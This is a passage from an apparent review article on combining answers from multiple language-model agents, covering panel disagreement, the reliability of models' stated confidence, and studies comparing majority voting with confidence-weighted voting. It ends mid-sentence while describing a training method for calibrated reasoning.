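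Whether a panel looks better also depends on what it is compared with. Liu mainly compared mixed panels with repeated samples of one model and with verifiers, and a mixed panel does better than repeated samples. On AIME 2024, thirty-two samples of Qwen3-235B reached 43.3%, well short of the four-model panel. Kohli used a much harder test, comparing the panel with its own best member and with an ideal of full independence. Liu concedes that voting doesn't beat the strongest member when the members are very unequal, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest.

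Liu's absolute scores may be unreliable. The panel got 46% on MMLU-Pro and 37% on GPQA, which look low for models of this strength, and the two grading errors among six cases suggest that it lost some points because of answer formats. These problems affect all the methods in the comparison, so the ranking may well hold, but the exact rates of shared error may be inaccurate.

### Disagreement on a good panel

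Disagreement among agents usually doesn't mean that something has gone wrong. In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) calculated how often a panel that is working properly is divided, with at least two agents on each side. With twenty independent agents that are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, but the panel is divided in about 61% of votes.

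The chance of a correct majority and the chance of a divided panel both approach 100% as the panel grows. If the agents are at least 80% accurate, a correct majority is always more likely than a divided panel. Below 80%, a divided panel becomes at least as likely once the panel is large enough, which takes 14 agents at 70% accuracy and 6 at 60%.

A verdict is still more likely to be right when more of the agents agree on it. For the five agents that are each right 70% of the time, a unanimous verdict is right 98.6% of the time, a 4-1 verdict 92.7%, and a 3-2 verdict 70%, which is no better than asking one agent. Only 17% of verdicts are unanimous, and 44% are 3-2. A system that passed every divided vote to a human would escalate five questions out of six, and the majority would have been right on most of them.

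Sasahara and colleagues propose comparing how often agents' votes are divided with how often they would be if the agents were independent, and treating fewer divided votes than expected as evidence that the agents depend on one another. Kohli's nine judges were unanimously right on 29% of items, compared with about 3% expected if they had been independent and every item equally hard. Easy questions and differences in accuracy between agents also reduce disagreement, so the comparison has to allow for both before it can count as evidence of shared errors. It also can't show which side of a split is right, because agents that are right 30% of the time divide exactly as often as agents that are right 70% of the time.

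## Does an agent's stated confidence show whether it is right?

An agent's stated confidence is a weak guide to whether its answer is right, so it is also a weak way to decide which side is correct when a panel splits. Language models tend to report high confidence on both easy and hard tasks, and one model's answers at 90% confidence can be much less accurate than another's. Agreement among repeated samples, the usual substitute, has similar faults.

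### How a system gets the number

In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) had models answer a question and then rate their confidence as an integer between a lower limit, meaning no confidence, and an upper limit, meaning absolute certainty. Lenz's *Beyond Benchmarks*, a 2026 study by a fact-checking company, prompted models to write two to four sentences of reasoning, then a verdict, then a certainty from 1 to 10. In both designs the model writes its answer before the number, so the answer is part of the text it uses to produce the number.

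A system can also ask a model for its confidence before the model answers. *Position* (2026), a paper on self-consistency in language models, separates a model's estimate of how well it will do on a question from its confidence in a solution it has already produced. The advance estimate helps in deciding whether to attempt a task, but voting requires confidence in a particular answer.

A model's stated confidence can change with the wording of the prompt. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* found that adding criticism, approval or irrelevant text to the prompt raised stated confidence and weakened its link to the model's internal probabilities. Instructing the model to report those probabilities made no significant difference. When the example scores in the prompt were all the same, the models' own scores bunched together.

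### Why the number tends to be too high

Training on human preferences is one likely cause. After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further on people's ratings of its replies. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict the ratings, and the first model learns to write replies that the reward model scores highly. Raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, as *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes, and the reward model learns that preference.

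*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* reports results consistent with this account. Models tuned to follow instructions had a calibration error of 0.287, compared with 0.191 for the base versions. But tuning changes many things at once, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the ratings.

Test scores give developers another reason to favor guessing. Most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that a guess then never scores worse than an admission of ignorance, and scores better on average if it has any chance of being right. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit. They propose announcing a threshold $t$ and deducting $t/(1-t)$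 points for each wrong answer. An answer with probability $p$ of being right then has an expected score of

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only if $p$ is above $t$. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points.

This argument is about whether a model answers or abstains, so it applies to stated confidence only indirectly. If a developer chooses between models on such scores, their stated confidence makes no difference. One of the ten benchmarks, Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), collects stated confidence but ranked models by accuracy alone. The calibration errors on its August 2025 leaderboard ranged from 34 to 89 points out of 100.

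Models also tend to repeat a few confidence values. Dai and Wang gave six models three standard tests and had them report confidence on a 0–100 scale. Each model's three most frequent values made up 78% to 92% of its reports. GPT-5.2 most often gave 95, and was right on 85% of those answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those. When the scale ran from 60 to 100, the models' reports still clustered near the top, which suggests that the high numbers are partly a default.

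Gemini's overall accuracy was 78%, so an answer given with a confidence of 100 was hardly more likely to be right than any other. Dai and Wang report an AUROC of 0.79 for the same model, but with confidence distributed this way, AUROC can't exceed about 0.57 unless averaging over the three tests hides large differences between them. The discrepancy also casts some doubt on their finding that a 0–20 scale works slightly better than 0–100.

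### When a model checks its own work

A model usually assesses an answer with the same knowledge and reasoning that produced it, so whatever caused a mistake can also make the mistake look right. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, studied self-assessment on 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro. Each task requires changing several files in an existing project, and automated tests check whether the changes work. A second agent running on the same model estimated the chance of success, either from the task and the existing code alone or after reading the finished changes.

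| Model | Tasks solved | Estimate before | Estimate after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

The figures in the paper's abstract, 77% predicted and 22% achieved, are for Gemini 3 Pro, which had the widest gap. The 77% is a reviewer agent's estimate of another agent's work, although both agents ran on the same model.

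Reading the finished changes didn't help the reviewers tell successes from failures. For all three models, AUROC was lower for estimates made after reading the change than for those made beforehand, though with 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance. On one task, the estimated chance of success beforehand was 45%, because the fix depended on an exact setting name that the agent couldn't look up. After reading a plausible-looking change, the reviewer estimated 82%, but the change failed.

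A reviewer from another company wasn't reliably stricter than the agent that wrote the changes. On 25 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex gave its own changes an average confidence of 74% and Gemini's changes 51%, but Gemini gave its own changes 72% and GPT's 91%.

Kaddour and colleagues' tables include a case of underconfidence, although they write that all their results show overconfidence. Claude Opus 4.5's estimates of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through the work to 17% at three quarters, ten points below its actual success rate. The drop was little help in identifying failures, because confidence fell slightly more on the runs that succeeded.

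Asking the reviewer to look for bugs lowered its estimates. For Claude Opus 4.5, this also raised AUROC to 0.64, but for GPT-5.2-Codex it lowered the estimates for good and bad changes about equally. Applying a standard statistical correction to GPT-5.2-Codex's original estimates gave a calibration error of 0.01, compared with 0.30 when it was asked to look for bugs. The correction doesn't change the ranking of the estimates, so AUROC stays at 0.58 and most of the corrected estimates must be fairly close to the 35% average.

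### Stated confidence and internal probability

If a model's internal probabilities contain better information than its stated confidence, part of the problem may be how the model converts those probabilities into a stated score. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* tested this on 30 open models from the LLaMA, Mistral and Qwen families, using eight tasks with fixed answer options. It compared each stated score with the probability the model assigned to its chosen option.

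Within a given model, task and prompt, the average correlation between the two scores was only 0.135, so one accounts for about 2% of the variation in the other. When the researchers averaged each score within every combination of model, task and prompt, the correlation between those averages was 0.48. Much of that came from differences between types of model. The correlation was 0.26 among the base models alone and zero among the instruction-tuned ones.

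The researchers describe stated confidence as a "lossy channel". If a model reports 9 out of 10 both when its internal probability is 0.7 and when it is 0.99, the report can't be used to tell the two cases apart. A wider spread of stated scores went with a higher correlation between stated confidence and internal probability, but also with a larger gap between them. Internal probabilities can also be poorly calibrated, so a mismatch alone doesn't show which measure is wrong.

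### Results on models of mid-2026

Developers no longer publish much about how well their models' confidence matches their accuracy. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) surveys the reports for major model releases and identifies the 2023 GPT-4 report as the last to include calibration curves. Most of the recent figures come from small outside studies.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested leading models from six companies on 41 questions about a folder of invented financial documents, asking each question three times. When the folder held only relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of at least 90 for every answer and was right on 83%. Claude Fable 5 gave a wider range of confidence scores, and its confidence bands imply an AUROC of about 0.72. The automatic grader rejected some correct answers because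 of their format, so the true gaps between confidence and accuracy may be smaller.

In Lee (2026), *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, six models tried to match three handwritten exam answers to their writers, who were 17, 28 and 45. The 17-year-old had written the most formal answer, which misled several models. Lee ran over a thousand sessions, but they all used the same three texts, so the results can't give general error rates.

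*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) tested stated confidence on open conjectures in geometry. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra listed conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving, then attempted them. It solved 9 of the 87 that remained after an audit.

| Study | Model | Average stated confidence | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
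| Sánchez, document questions | GPT-5.6 Sol | 98% | 83% |
| Sánchez, document questions | Claude Fable 5 | 92% | 89% |
| Lee, matching authors | GPT-5.6 Sol | 64% | 63% |
| Lee, matching authors | Claude Fable 5 | 67% | 94% |
| Lee, matching authors | DeepSeek V4 | 88% | 23% |
| Khaitan and colleagues, open conjectures | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | 62% | 10% |

GPT-5.6 Sol was 15 points too confident on the documents and almost exactly calibrated on the exam answers, and its Ultra version was 51 points too confident on the conjectures. No single correction would fit all three results. Stated confidence can also mislead when comparing models. In Lee's test, the least accurate model was also the most confident, so a vote weighted by confidence would have given it the most influence.

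Other agent studies also found overconfidence, with one partial exception. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), GPT-5.1's confidence exceeded its success rate on all five benchmarks, with calibration errors from 0.24 to 0.66. In the exception, *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026), an agent reviewed a data analysis and estimated how many of 100 reruns would reach a more positive conclusion. Its estimates were cautious, mostly between 30 and 70, but their rank correlation with the actual share was only 0.34 for data with a real effect and 0.18 for data without one.

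*Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that the judgements of GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro matched their stated confidence more closely than those of their predecessors did. The newer models are more consistent in this sense, but their judgements can still be wrong when they match the stated confidence.

### Agreement as a substitute

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) is the largest test of agreement among samples as a measure of confidence, with 265,000 samples. As coursework, 53 graduate students each put assigned questions to two model set-ups, 50 times per question. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, which has four options per question, and from the AIME mathematics competition, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

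Majorities were correct more often when agreement was higher, but the rank correlation was only 0.20 to 0.59, depending on the model and the test. The correlation was higher on AIME, where wrong answers can vary more. In the GPQA results below, each student's 50 samples on one question count as one entry.

| Model | Entries with at least 80% agreement | Majority wrong, all entries | Majority wrong, entries with at least 80% agreement |
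|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 62% | 48% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, step-by-step reasoning | 59% | 42% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 52% | 48% |

GPT-4.1, which Ding calls the frontier model, gave the most consistent answers, but its error rate was only four points lower when agreement among those answers was high. Many of its mistakes recurred across runs, and on 28% of the questions, every student who ran GPT-4.1 got a confident wrong answer.

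Some of the agreement came from the position of the options. Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, and the content of GPT-4.1's majority answer stayed the same in every order for only 56% of them. Both models tested this way chose option D too rarely, whatever it contained.

The 48% error rate isn't a reliable estimate for current systems. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025 and isn't a reasoning model, and the students didn't ask it to reason step by step, though doing so helped the smaller model considerably. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026), which reanalyzes the data, notes that the students also wrote their own prompts and didn't record the exact model versions. Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions with a fixed prompt and recorded versions. GPT-4.1's answers again agreed with each other more often than GPT-4.1-mini's, but both models were right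 on 48% of the questions.

A small check on newer Claude models, using ten samples on each of 48 questions, gave similar results. Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. Sonnet 4.6 had a 20% error rate at that level of agreement, and its rank correlation was 0.74, well above any GPT-4.1 result. Ding suspects that a few GPQA questions are ambiguous or have the wrong answer key.

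Ding also compared how well agreement and stated confidence predicted correctness on 50 GPQA questions with GPT-4.1-mini. The rank correlation with correctness was 0.31 for agreement and 0.21 for stated confidence, but with so few questions the difference could easily be due to chance.

Even a model that answers a question correctly every time can be misled. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took 995 questions that a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had answered correctly in all 30 attempts. When they added misleading context, such as other agents favoring a wrong answer, accuracy fell to 33.8%.

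### Confidence on real claims

Unlike test questions, most claims that people want checked have no answer key. Lenz gave 1,000 claims that users had submitted since May 2026 to five models with web search: Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research. Claude Opus 4.8 replaced Fable 5 on about 140 claims. For each claim, the models chose one of five verdicts ranging from True to False.

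The models disagreed on 63% of the 997 claims with a full set of verdicts. In most of these cases they were only one step apart, for instance True against Mostly True. They differed by at least two steps on 23% of claims, and on 3% one model chose True and another False. The study has no correct verdicts to compare with, so it can't show which model was right when they disagreed, or whether they were right when they all agreed.

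Confidence was high, with 76% of answers at 9 or 10, but the models used the scale differently. Gemini gave a 10 on 69% of claims and Fable 5 on 18%. The models agreed more on verdicts than on confidence scores, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77 for verdicts and 0.44 for confidence (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

Gemini may have given some of its confidence scores on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means certain. It gave 1, the lowest possible score, on 24 claims and never gave a score from 2 to 7. All 24 answers were a plain True or False, the verdicts on which models were usually most confident. If so, a system that used these scores without correcting them would treat some of Gemini's most confident answers as its least confident.

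Together, the five confidence scores helped identify disputed claims. Verdicts differed by two or more steps on 3% of claims when every model gave a score of at least 9, and on 54% when at least one model gave 6 or less. The type of verdict explains part of this pattern. Models gave 9 or 10 to 92% of their True verdicts but only 49% of their Mostly True ones, and models have more room to disagree on claims that attract middle verdicts.

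### What the number is good for

Stated confidence can help with ranking even when its values are far too high. In Khaitan and colleagues' experiment, the model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.71. The model solved 4 of the 17 conjectures it had rated at 75% or more, and 5 of the other 70. The success rate was about three times as high in the first group, though the size of this advantage is uncertain because there were so few successes. The stated probabilities added up to 54 expected solutions, but the model solved 9.

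Agreement is useful for deciding how much computation to use. In a simulation on the students' data, Ding stopped sampling once the answers agreed, which cut the average number of samples from 50 to about 20 without raising the error rate. Many of the agreed answers were still wrong, but 30 more samples wouldn't have corrected them.

Stated confidence should be read as a probability only after a test on the same task, with the same model, prompt and scale, using questions with known answers. Estimating accuracy at one confidence level to within ten percentage points takes about 60 independent answers at that level, if accuracy is near 80%. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* also recommends checking the spread of the scores, and not using them for fine distinctions if they cluster at 9 and 10.

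## Does weighting votes by confidence beat counting them?

Weighting votes by stated confidence usually gives about the same accuracy as counting them. In two large tests, with 1,189 and 1,500 questions, the two methods' accuracy was within half a percentage point. In a small test of one model, weighting was more accurate by five points. For individual models on individual benchmarks, the difference has been larger than that, sometimes in favor of weighting and sometimes in favor of counting.

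Weighting votes by confidence is appealing because it can require far fewer samples than a plain count. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld and colleagues, 2025) supports this with the calculation described earlier, in which right answers carry twice the weight of wrong ones. *Beyond Confidence* (Kook, So and colleagues, 2026) lists that paper among those behind the wide use of confidence-based voting on questions that a model answers in one go, without tools. The calculation is sound, but it assumes the two-to-one advantage. If a model states 0.95 when it is right and 0.90 when it is wrong, its right answers carry only about 6% more weight.

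### Five rules on five open models

*Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) compared the widest range of voting rules. It appeared at ICML, a major machine-learning conference, as *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*. The study used five open models released in 2025 and four sets of two-answer questions. Three of the sets had 100 questions each: BoolQ, which tests factual knowledge; Com2Sense, which asks whether an everyday scenario makes sense; and a set asking for forecasts of events after the models' training data ended. The fourth set was 35 yes/no questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which covers expert-level material.

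Each model answered every question 25 times per prompt at each of two temperatures. The voting rules were a majority vote, the highest-confidence rule, a confidence-weighted vote and two rules that use the models' predictions of how other models will answer. No rule consistently beat the average accuracy of a single answer. The figures below are for the higher temperature.

| Questions and model | One sample | Majority vote | Highest-confidence rule | Confidence-weighted vote |
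|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, Gemma-3-4B | 61.1% | 61.0% | 62.2% | 62.1% |
| BoolQ, GPT-OSS-20B | 74.0% | 79.9% | 74.4% | 78.0% |
| BoolQ, GPT-OSS-120B | 80.1% | 80.0% | 79.9% | 84.0% |
| BoolQ, Qwen3-32B | 74.8% | 77.0% | 74.0% | 73.8% |
| BoolQ, Qwen3-235B | 69.9% | 69.9% | 68.7% | 71.2% |
| Last Exam, Gemma-3-4B | 27.3% | 28.7% | 25.8% | 28.6% |
| Last Exam, GPT-OSS-20B | 10.1% | 11.7% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
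| Last Exam, GPT-OSS-120B | 11.7% | 8.7% | 2.8% | 8.4% |
| Last Exam, Qwen3-32B | 28.2% | 25.1% | 22.9% | 17.3% |
| Last Exam, Qwen3-235B | 21.4% | 20.2% | 14.6% | 14.6% |

GPT-OSS-120B's results could be cited for or against using stated confidence, but neither is strong evidence. Confidence weighting raised its accuracy on BoolQ from 80.1% for a single sample to 84.0%, while the highest-confidence rule lowered its accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam from 11.7% to 2.8%. The Humanity's Last Exam test had only 35 questions, of which the highest-confidence rule got one right and the majority vote got three. Their 95% intervals overlap, at 0% to 8.6% for the highest-confidence rule and 0% to 17.2% for the majority. The intervals on BoolQ also overlap, at 76% to 90% for the weighted vote and 72% to 87% for the majority.

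Guessing would score about 50% on yes/no questions, so all five models did much worse than chance on the exam. The exam's organisers had screened questions against leading models and kept those the models got wrong. A yes/no question is most likely to pass that screening if its wrong answer is plausible, and the same questions seem to mislead all five models. Condorcet's theorem predicts that voting will do badly on such questions. They are hard for any voting rule, so results on them are a poor guide to how a rule does on ordinary questions.

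The majority vote is a better baseline than a single sample for judging what the weights add. Gemma-3-4B has no Com2Sense result, which leaves 19 combinations of model and benchmark. The confidence-weighted vote scored higher than the majority vote in 7, lower in 9 and within half a point of it in 3. The highest-confidence rule scored higher than the majority vote in 6, lower in 11 and within half a point of it in 2. Without the exam questions, confidence weighting raised accuracy by an average of 0.1 points over counting.

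Even in this comparison, some of the differences may come from the prompts. The majority vote used replies to a prompt that asked only for an answer, while the weighted vote used separate replies to a prompt that also asked for a confidence from 0 to 100.

Every rule scored between 41% and 55% on the forecasts. The models had no search results, and if none of them has any information about an event, no way of combining their answers will help.

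The Com2Sense figures look wrong. For three of the four models, the majority vote scored more than 20 points below the average single sample (38.9% against 62.5% for GPT-OSS-20B). For both figures to be correct, the right answer must have appeared in at least 39% of samples, on average, on the questions where it lost the vote. With votes that close, the winner should often change from one batch of samples to the next. Yet changing the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 changed the most frequent answer in only 1.5% of Com2Sense cases. A scoring fault seems more likely than a real effect of voting.

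### The surprisingly popular answer

One of the two prediction-based rules, the "surprisingly popular" algorithm (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017), is meant for questions that most voters get wrong. Each voter gives an answer and predicts how the votes will divide. The answer that gets more votes than the voters predicted wins.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues explain the rule with the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. (The capital is Harrisburg.) Suppose 80% of voters wrongly say yes and expect 95% of voters to say the same. The other 20% know the answer is no, but they also know that Philadelphia is more famous, so they predict that 80% will say yes. The average prediction for yes is

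$$0.80 \times 0.95 + 0.20 \times 0.80 = 0.92$$

No wins because it gets 20% of the votes, more than the predicted 8%, while Yes gets 80%, less than the predicted 92%. A confidence-weighted vote would also pick No only if the informed voters stated more than four times the confidence of the others, which is impossible if the others are at least 25% sure.

The rule needs a minority of voters who know the answer and also know that most others don't. Repeated samples of one model are unlikely to contain such a minority, because they all draw on the same knowledge. A panel of different models could contain one, if one model had learned a fact that the others hadn't and could predict that they would get the answer wrong.

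In the experiment, the rule averaged one point more than the majority vote over the 19 combinations, but about two thirds of that gain came from the doubtful Com2Sense figures. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also reversed the rule so that it picked the less surprising answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, the reversed rule was right 80% of the time, so the original was right only about 20% of the time. An appendix to the paper reports large gains for the original rule on the exam, but the per-model results don't show them. Compared with the majority vote, the original rule scored five points higher for Qwen3-235B, two points lower for Qwen3-32B and almost the same for the other three models.

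The models were better at predicting how other models would vote than at judging whether their own answers were right. Their stated confidence followed an answer's expected popularity nearly as closely as it followed correctness. If agents are more confident in answers they expect to be popular, weighting votes by confidence increases the leading answer's margin.

### Agreement without any knowledge

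Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested whether models agree even when a question has no right answer. They showed the models 10,000 random 32-character strings and asked them to choose A, B, C or D for each. The correlation between some pairs of models still reached 0.35, and the pattern was similar at temperatures 0 and 1.

They measured this with Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that two models would reach just through their general preferences for certain letters. A shared preference for A therefore can't explain the result, and something in the strings, perhaps as simple as a capital B, must have led the models to the same choice. A panel can therefore produce a clear majority on a question that none of its members can answer.

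The paper also examines mathematics problems where the most frequent answer was wrong, drawing on 128 problems from each of two sets and 200 samples per problem. On the MATH set, the most common wrong answer made up 65% to 87% of all wrong answers, depending on the model, compared with 20% to 63% on the harder AIME problems. The scattering of wrong answers over many numbers, as in Liu's experiments, explains more of voting's success in mathematics than the reason Denisov-Blanch and colleagues give, which is that an external check can filter out wrong answers. A check can't be the whole explanation, since Wang and colleagues raised PaLM's accuracy by 18 points with a plain vote and no check.

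On most panels it is better to check the questions on which agents disagree, although the lay summary of *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning* suggests that agreement may be a useful warning sign that a question needs checking. In Kota's prediction-market study, unanimous verdicts with high average confidence were right 97.87% of the time and covered 47% of the questions.

### Eight changed verdicts in 1,189

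Kota's study is the largest test in which weighting votes by stated confidence beat counting them. Its three models first answered each question without seeing one another's replies.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B alone | 81.24% |
| OpenAI model alone | 82.34% |
| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 82.42% |
| Majority vote | 82.93% |
| Confidence-weighted vote | 83.43% |
| Vote after the models read one another's reasoning | 76.11% |

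The weighted vote got 12 more of the 1,189 questions right than the best single model, a gain of 1.01 points. Kota calls this gain significant, but the table of paired tests compares the group methods only with one another. Using three models accounted for six of the 12 questions, and weighting their votes added the other six.

Kota reports that the weighted vote alone was right on seven questions and the majority vote alone on one. When two rules disagree on a yes/no question, one of them must be right, so the weights changed exactly eight verdicts in the whole study. If each change had been equally likely to help or hurt, a split of 7 to 1 or more in either direction would have a probability of 18/256, or 7%, which is above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The evidence is probably weaker than this suggests, because the 1,189 questions came from only 703 separate markets,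 and some of the eight may be near-copies of each other.

The accuracies by category show that weighting corrected four sports verdicts, two about cryptocurrencies and one about politics, but introduced an error in one about climate and weather.

The models split two to one on roughly 18% of questions, so weighting could have changed about 210 verdicts. It changed so few because, if the rule simply adds up the stated figures, a lone dissenter wins only by stating more confidence than the other two agents combined. On the 80 election questions, the best single model was right on 95.0% and the panel on 91.3%, because the other two models sometimes outvoted a correct answer. Weighting changed none of those verdicts.

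Correlated errors also limited what any voting rule could gain. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69, which makes the three models equivalent to about 1.4 independent voters. When all three are wrong, no weighting can select the right answer because none of them gave it.

### One small model in two tests

Stan and Napoletano (2026), in *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices*, found no benefit from weighting votes by stated confidence. Their council of Gemma-3-27B, Phi-4 and GPT-4.1-nano judged 1,500 claims as true or false, three times each. The confidence-weighted vote was right 73.2% of the time and a plain count 73.4%. The best single member, which they picked using separate questions, was right 74.4% of the time. The council's stated confidence averaged about 0.83, ten points above its accuracy.

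Stated confidence was slightly more useful for reporting how reliable a verdict was. When Stan and Napoletano used the average confidence of the agents that chose the winning answer as the verdict's confidence, the calibration error was 0.117. It was 0.160 when they used the winner's share of the votes, partly because that method treats a unanimous vote as certain, and the council's unanimous verdicts were wrong 18% of the time.

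Weights based on *measured* accuracy did better. Stan and Napoletano estimated each member's reliability from about 25 labeled questions and reached 75.1%, which was 1.7 points above counting (95% interval 1.0 to 2.4). Standard log-odds weights would not have produced this gain. The measured reliabilities of 0.738, 0.684 and 0.678 give weights of 1.04, 0.77 and 0.74, so no member could outvote the other two. Stan and Napoletano's method rescales the reliabilities before turning them into weights, which can let the strongest member outvote the others. It also uses what each agent endorsed or rejected during three rounds of discussion. Its lead over the best single member was only 0.6 points and could be due to chance.

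The most favorable result for stated confidence comes from GPT-4.1-nano, one of the council's three members. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* sampled it 16 times per question on eight classification tasks. A majority vote scored 73.1%. Weighting votes by three phrases, from "uncertain" to "very confident", scored 75.3%, and weighting them by a score from 0 to 10 scored 78.3%. The numeric scores were also much more spread out than the phrases, so the weights differed more between votes.

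The majority vote in this test used replies to a prompt that didn't ask about confidence, so the three methods didn't all combine the same answers. Asking for a score may have changed the answers. This is less of a concern because removing the confidence question made no difference to accuracy in the same paper's experiments on open models, but those experiments didn't include GPT-4.1-nano. Taking the majority vote from the answers given with the scores would have avoided the problem. The paper presents the test only as an illustration.

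Confidence may have helped in one test and not in the other because models use the same scale differently. Sixteen samples of one model share the same scoring habits, so a 9 and a 6 may reflect a real difference between two attempts. On a council of different models, the weights partly reflect which model gave the answer.

The table compares the tests of stated confidence. Each figure for Denisov-Blanch and colleagues is an average over the five models and excludes Com2Sense.

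| Test | Panel | Questions | Counting | Confidence-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denisov-Blanch and colleagues, BoolQ | 25 samples of one model | 100 | 73.6% | 73.8% |
| Denisov-Blanch and colleagues, forecasts | 25 samples of one model | 100 | 50.1% | 50.5% |
| Denisov-Blanch and colleagues, Last Exam | 25 samples of one model | 35 | 18.9% | 15.6% |
| Stan and Napoletano | Three models | 1,500, three runs | 73.4% | 73.2% |
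| Kota | Three models | 1,189 | 82.9% | 83.4% |
| *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, phrases | 16 samples of GPT-4.1-nano | Eight tasks | 73.1% | 75.3% |
| *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, 0–10 scores | 16 samples of GPT-4.1-nano | Eight tasks | 73.1% | 78.3% |

### Ranking answers to the same question

The results conflict less than they seem to, because a weighted vote depends only on how confidence differs among answers to the *same* question, and neither calibration nor an AUROC computed over many questions measures those differences separately.

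Suppose a model answers equal numbers of easy and hard yes/no questions. On each easy question, it is right in 90% of samples and always states a confidence of 0.90. On each hard question, it is right in 30% of samples and always states 0.30. The model is perfectly calibrated, and its AUROC over all the samples is 0.81. Weighting votes by confidence still never changes a verdict, because all the samples on any one question carry the same weight. The weighted vote therefore gets hard questions wrong wherever counting does.

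A more suitable measure compares right and wrong answers within each question. Let $Q$ be the set of questions that received both right and wrong answers, and for each question $q$ let $R_q$ be the right answers and $U_q$ the wrong ones. Then

$$W = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} \frac{1}{|R_q|\,|U_q|}\sum_{i \in R_q}\sum_{j \in U_q}\left(\mathbb{1}[c_i > c_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{1}[c_i = c_j]\right)$$

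This is an AUROC calculated separately for each question and then averaged. The model in the example scores 0.5, the same as chance.

A good score on this measure doesn't guarantee better verdicts. Weighting can improve accuracy only on questions where the majority is wrong and some agents are right. An agent's confidence might rank answers well on questions the majority already gets right and badly on the rest. $W$ would then look good even though weighting lowered accuracy. This would happen if agents were more confident in popular answers. The safest check is to apply both rules to the same labeled answers and look at the verdicts that change. If as few verdicts change as in Kota's study, this takes thousands of questions.

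Kook and colleagues show that differences in confidence between attempts at the same question can disappear. They studied agents that search the web or a fixed set of documents, using five models, four benchmarks and eight attempts per question. They derived the vote weights from token probabilities, not stated confidence. Weighted voting was more accurate than a simple majority in 12 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, equally accurate in 6 and less accurate in 2, with an average gain of 0.9 points.

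Kook and colleagues identify copying as the cause. When an agent repeats words from a page it has just retrieved, it assigns them a high probability because they are already in its context, whether or not the page answers the question. In the setting they examined most closely, the typical attempt copied 93% of its content words. Differences between attempts at the same question made up 39% of the variation in confidence on questions with the least copying, but only 20% on those with the most. Average confidence was also almost as high on questions where all eight attempts were wrong as on the questions where it peaked.

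They then replaced confidence with the share of words in the agent's final answer that also appear in the best-matching document it retrieved. This weight doesn't depend on the model's probabilities. In the same setting, accuracy was 62.0% for a simple majority, 65.7% with token-probability weights and 71.1% with the word-overlap weights. Weighting can therefore add several points of accuracy when the weights reflect something about the particular answer. An answer that closely follows a misleading document would still get a high weight.

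### Training a model to separate good attempts from bad

Training can also make confidence more useful for voting. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* trained the same 7-billion-parameter model in several ways and compared majority voting with confidence-weighted voting for three of the resulting models.

The first method, GRPO, rewards only correct final answers. The second, RLCR, has the model state a confidence $p$ and adds a penalty proportional to $(y-p)^2$, where $y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This rewards the model for stating confidence that matches its accuracy.

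The paper's own method, RLCM, works on the reasoning that leads up to the answer. It cuts the reasoning off at several points and has the model answer immediately, four times from each point. A point counts as good if at least half of these answers are right. Meanwhile a small added network, called a probe, reads the model's internal state at each point and estimates its chance of success. The training reward is

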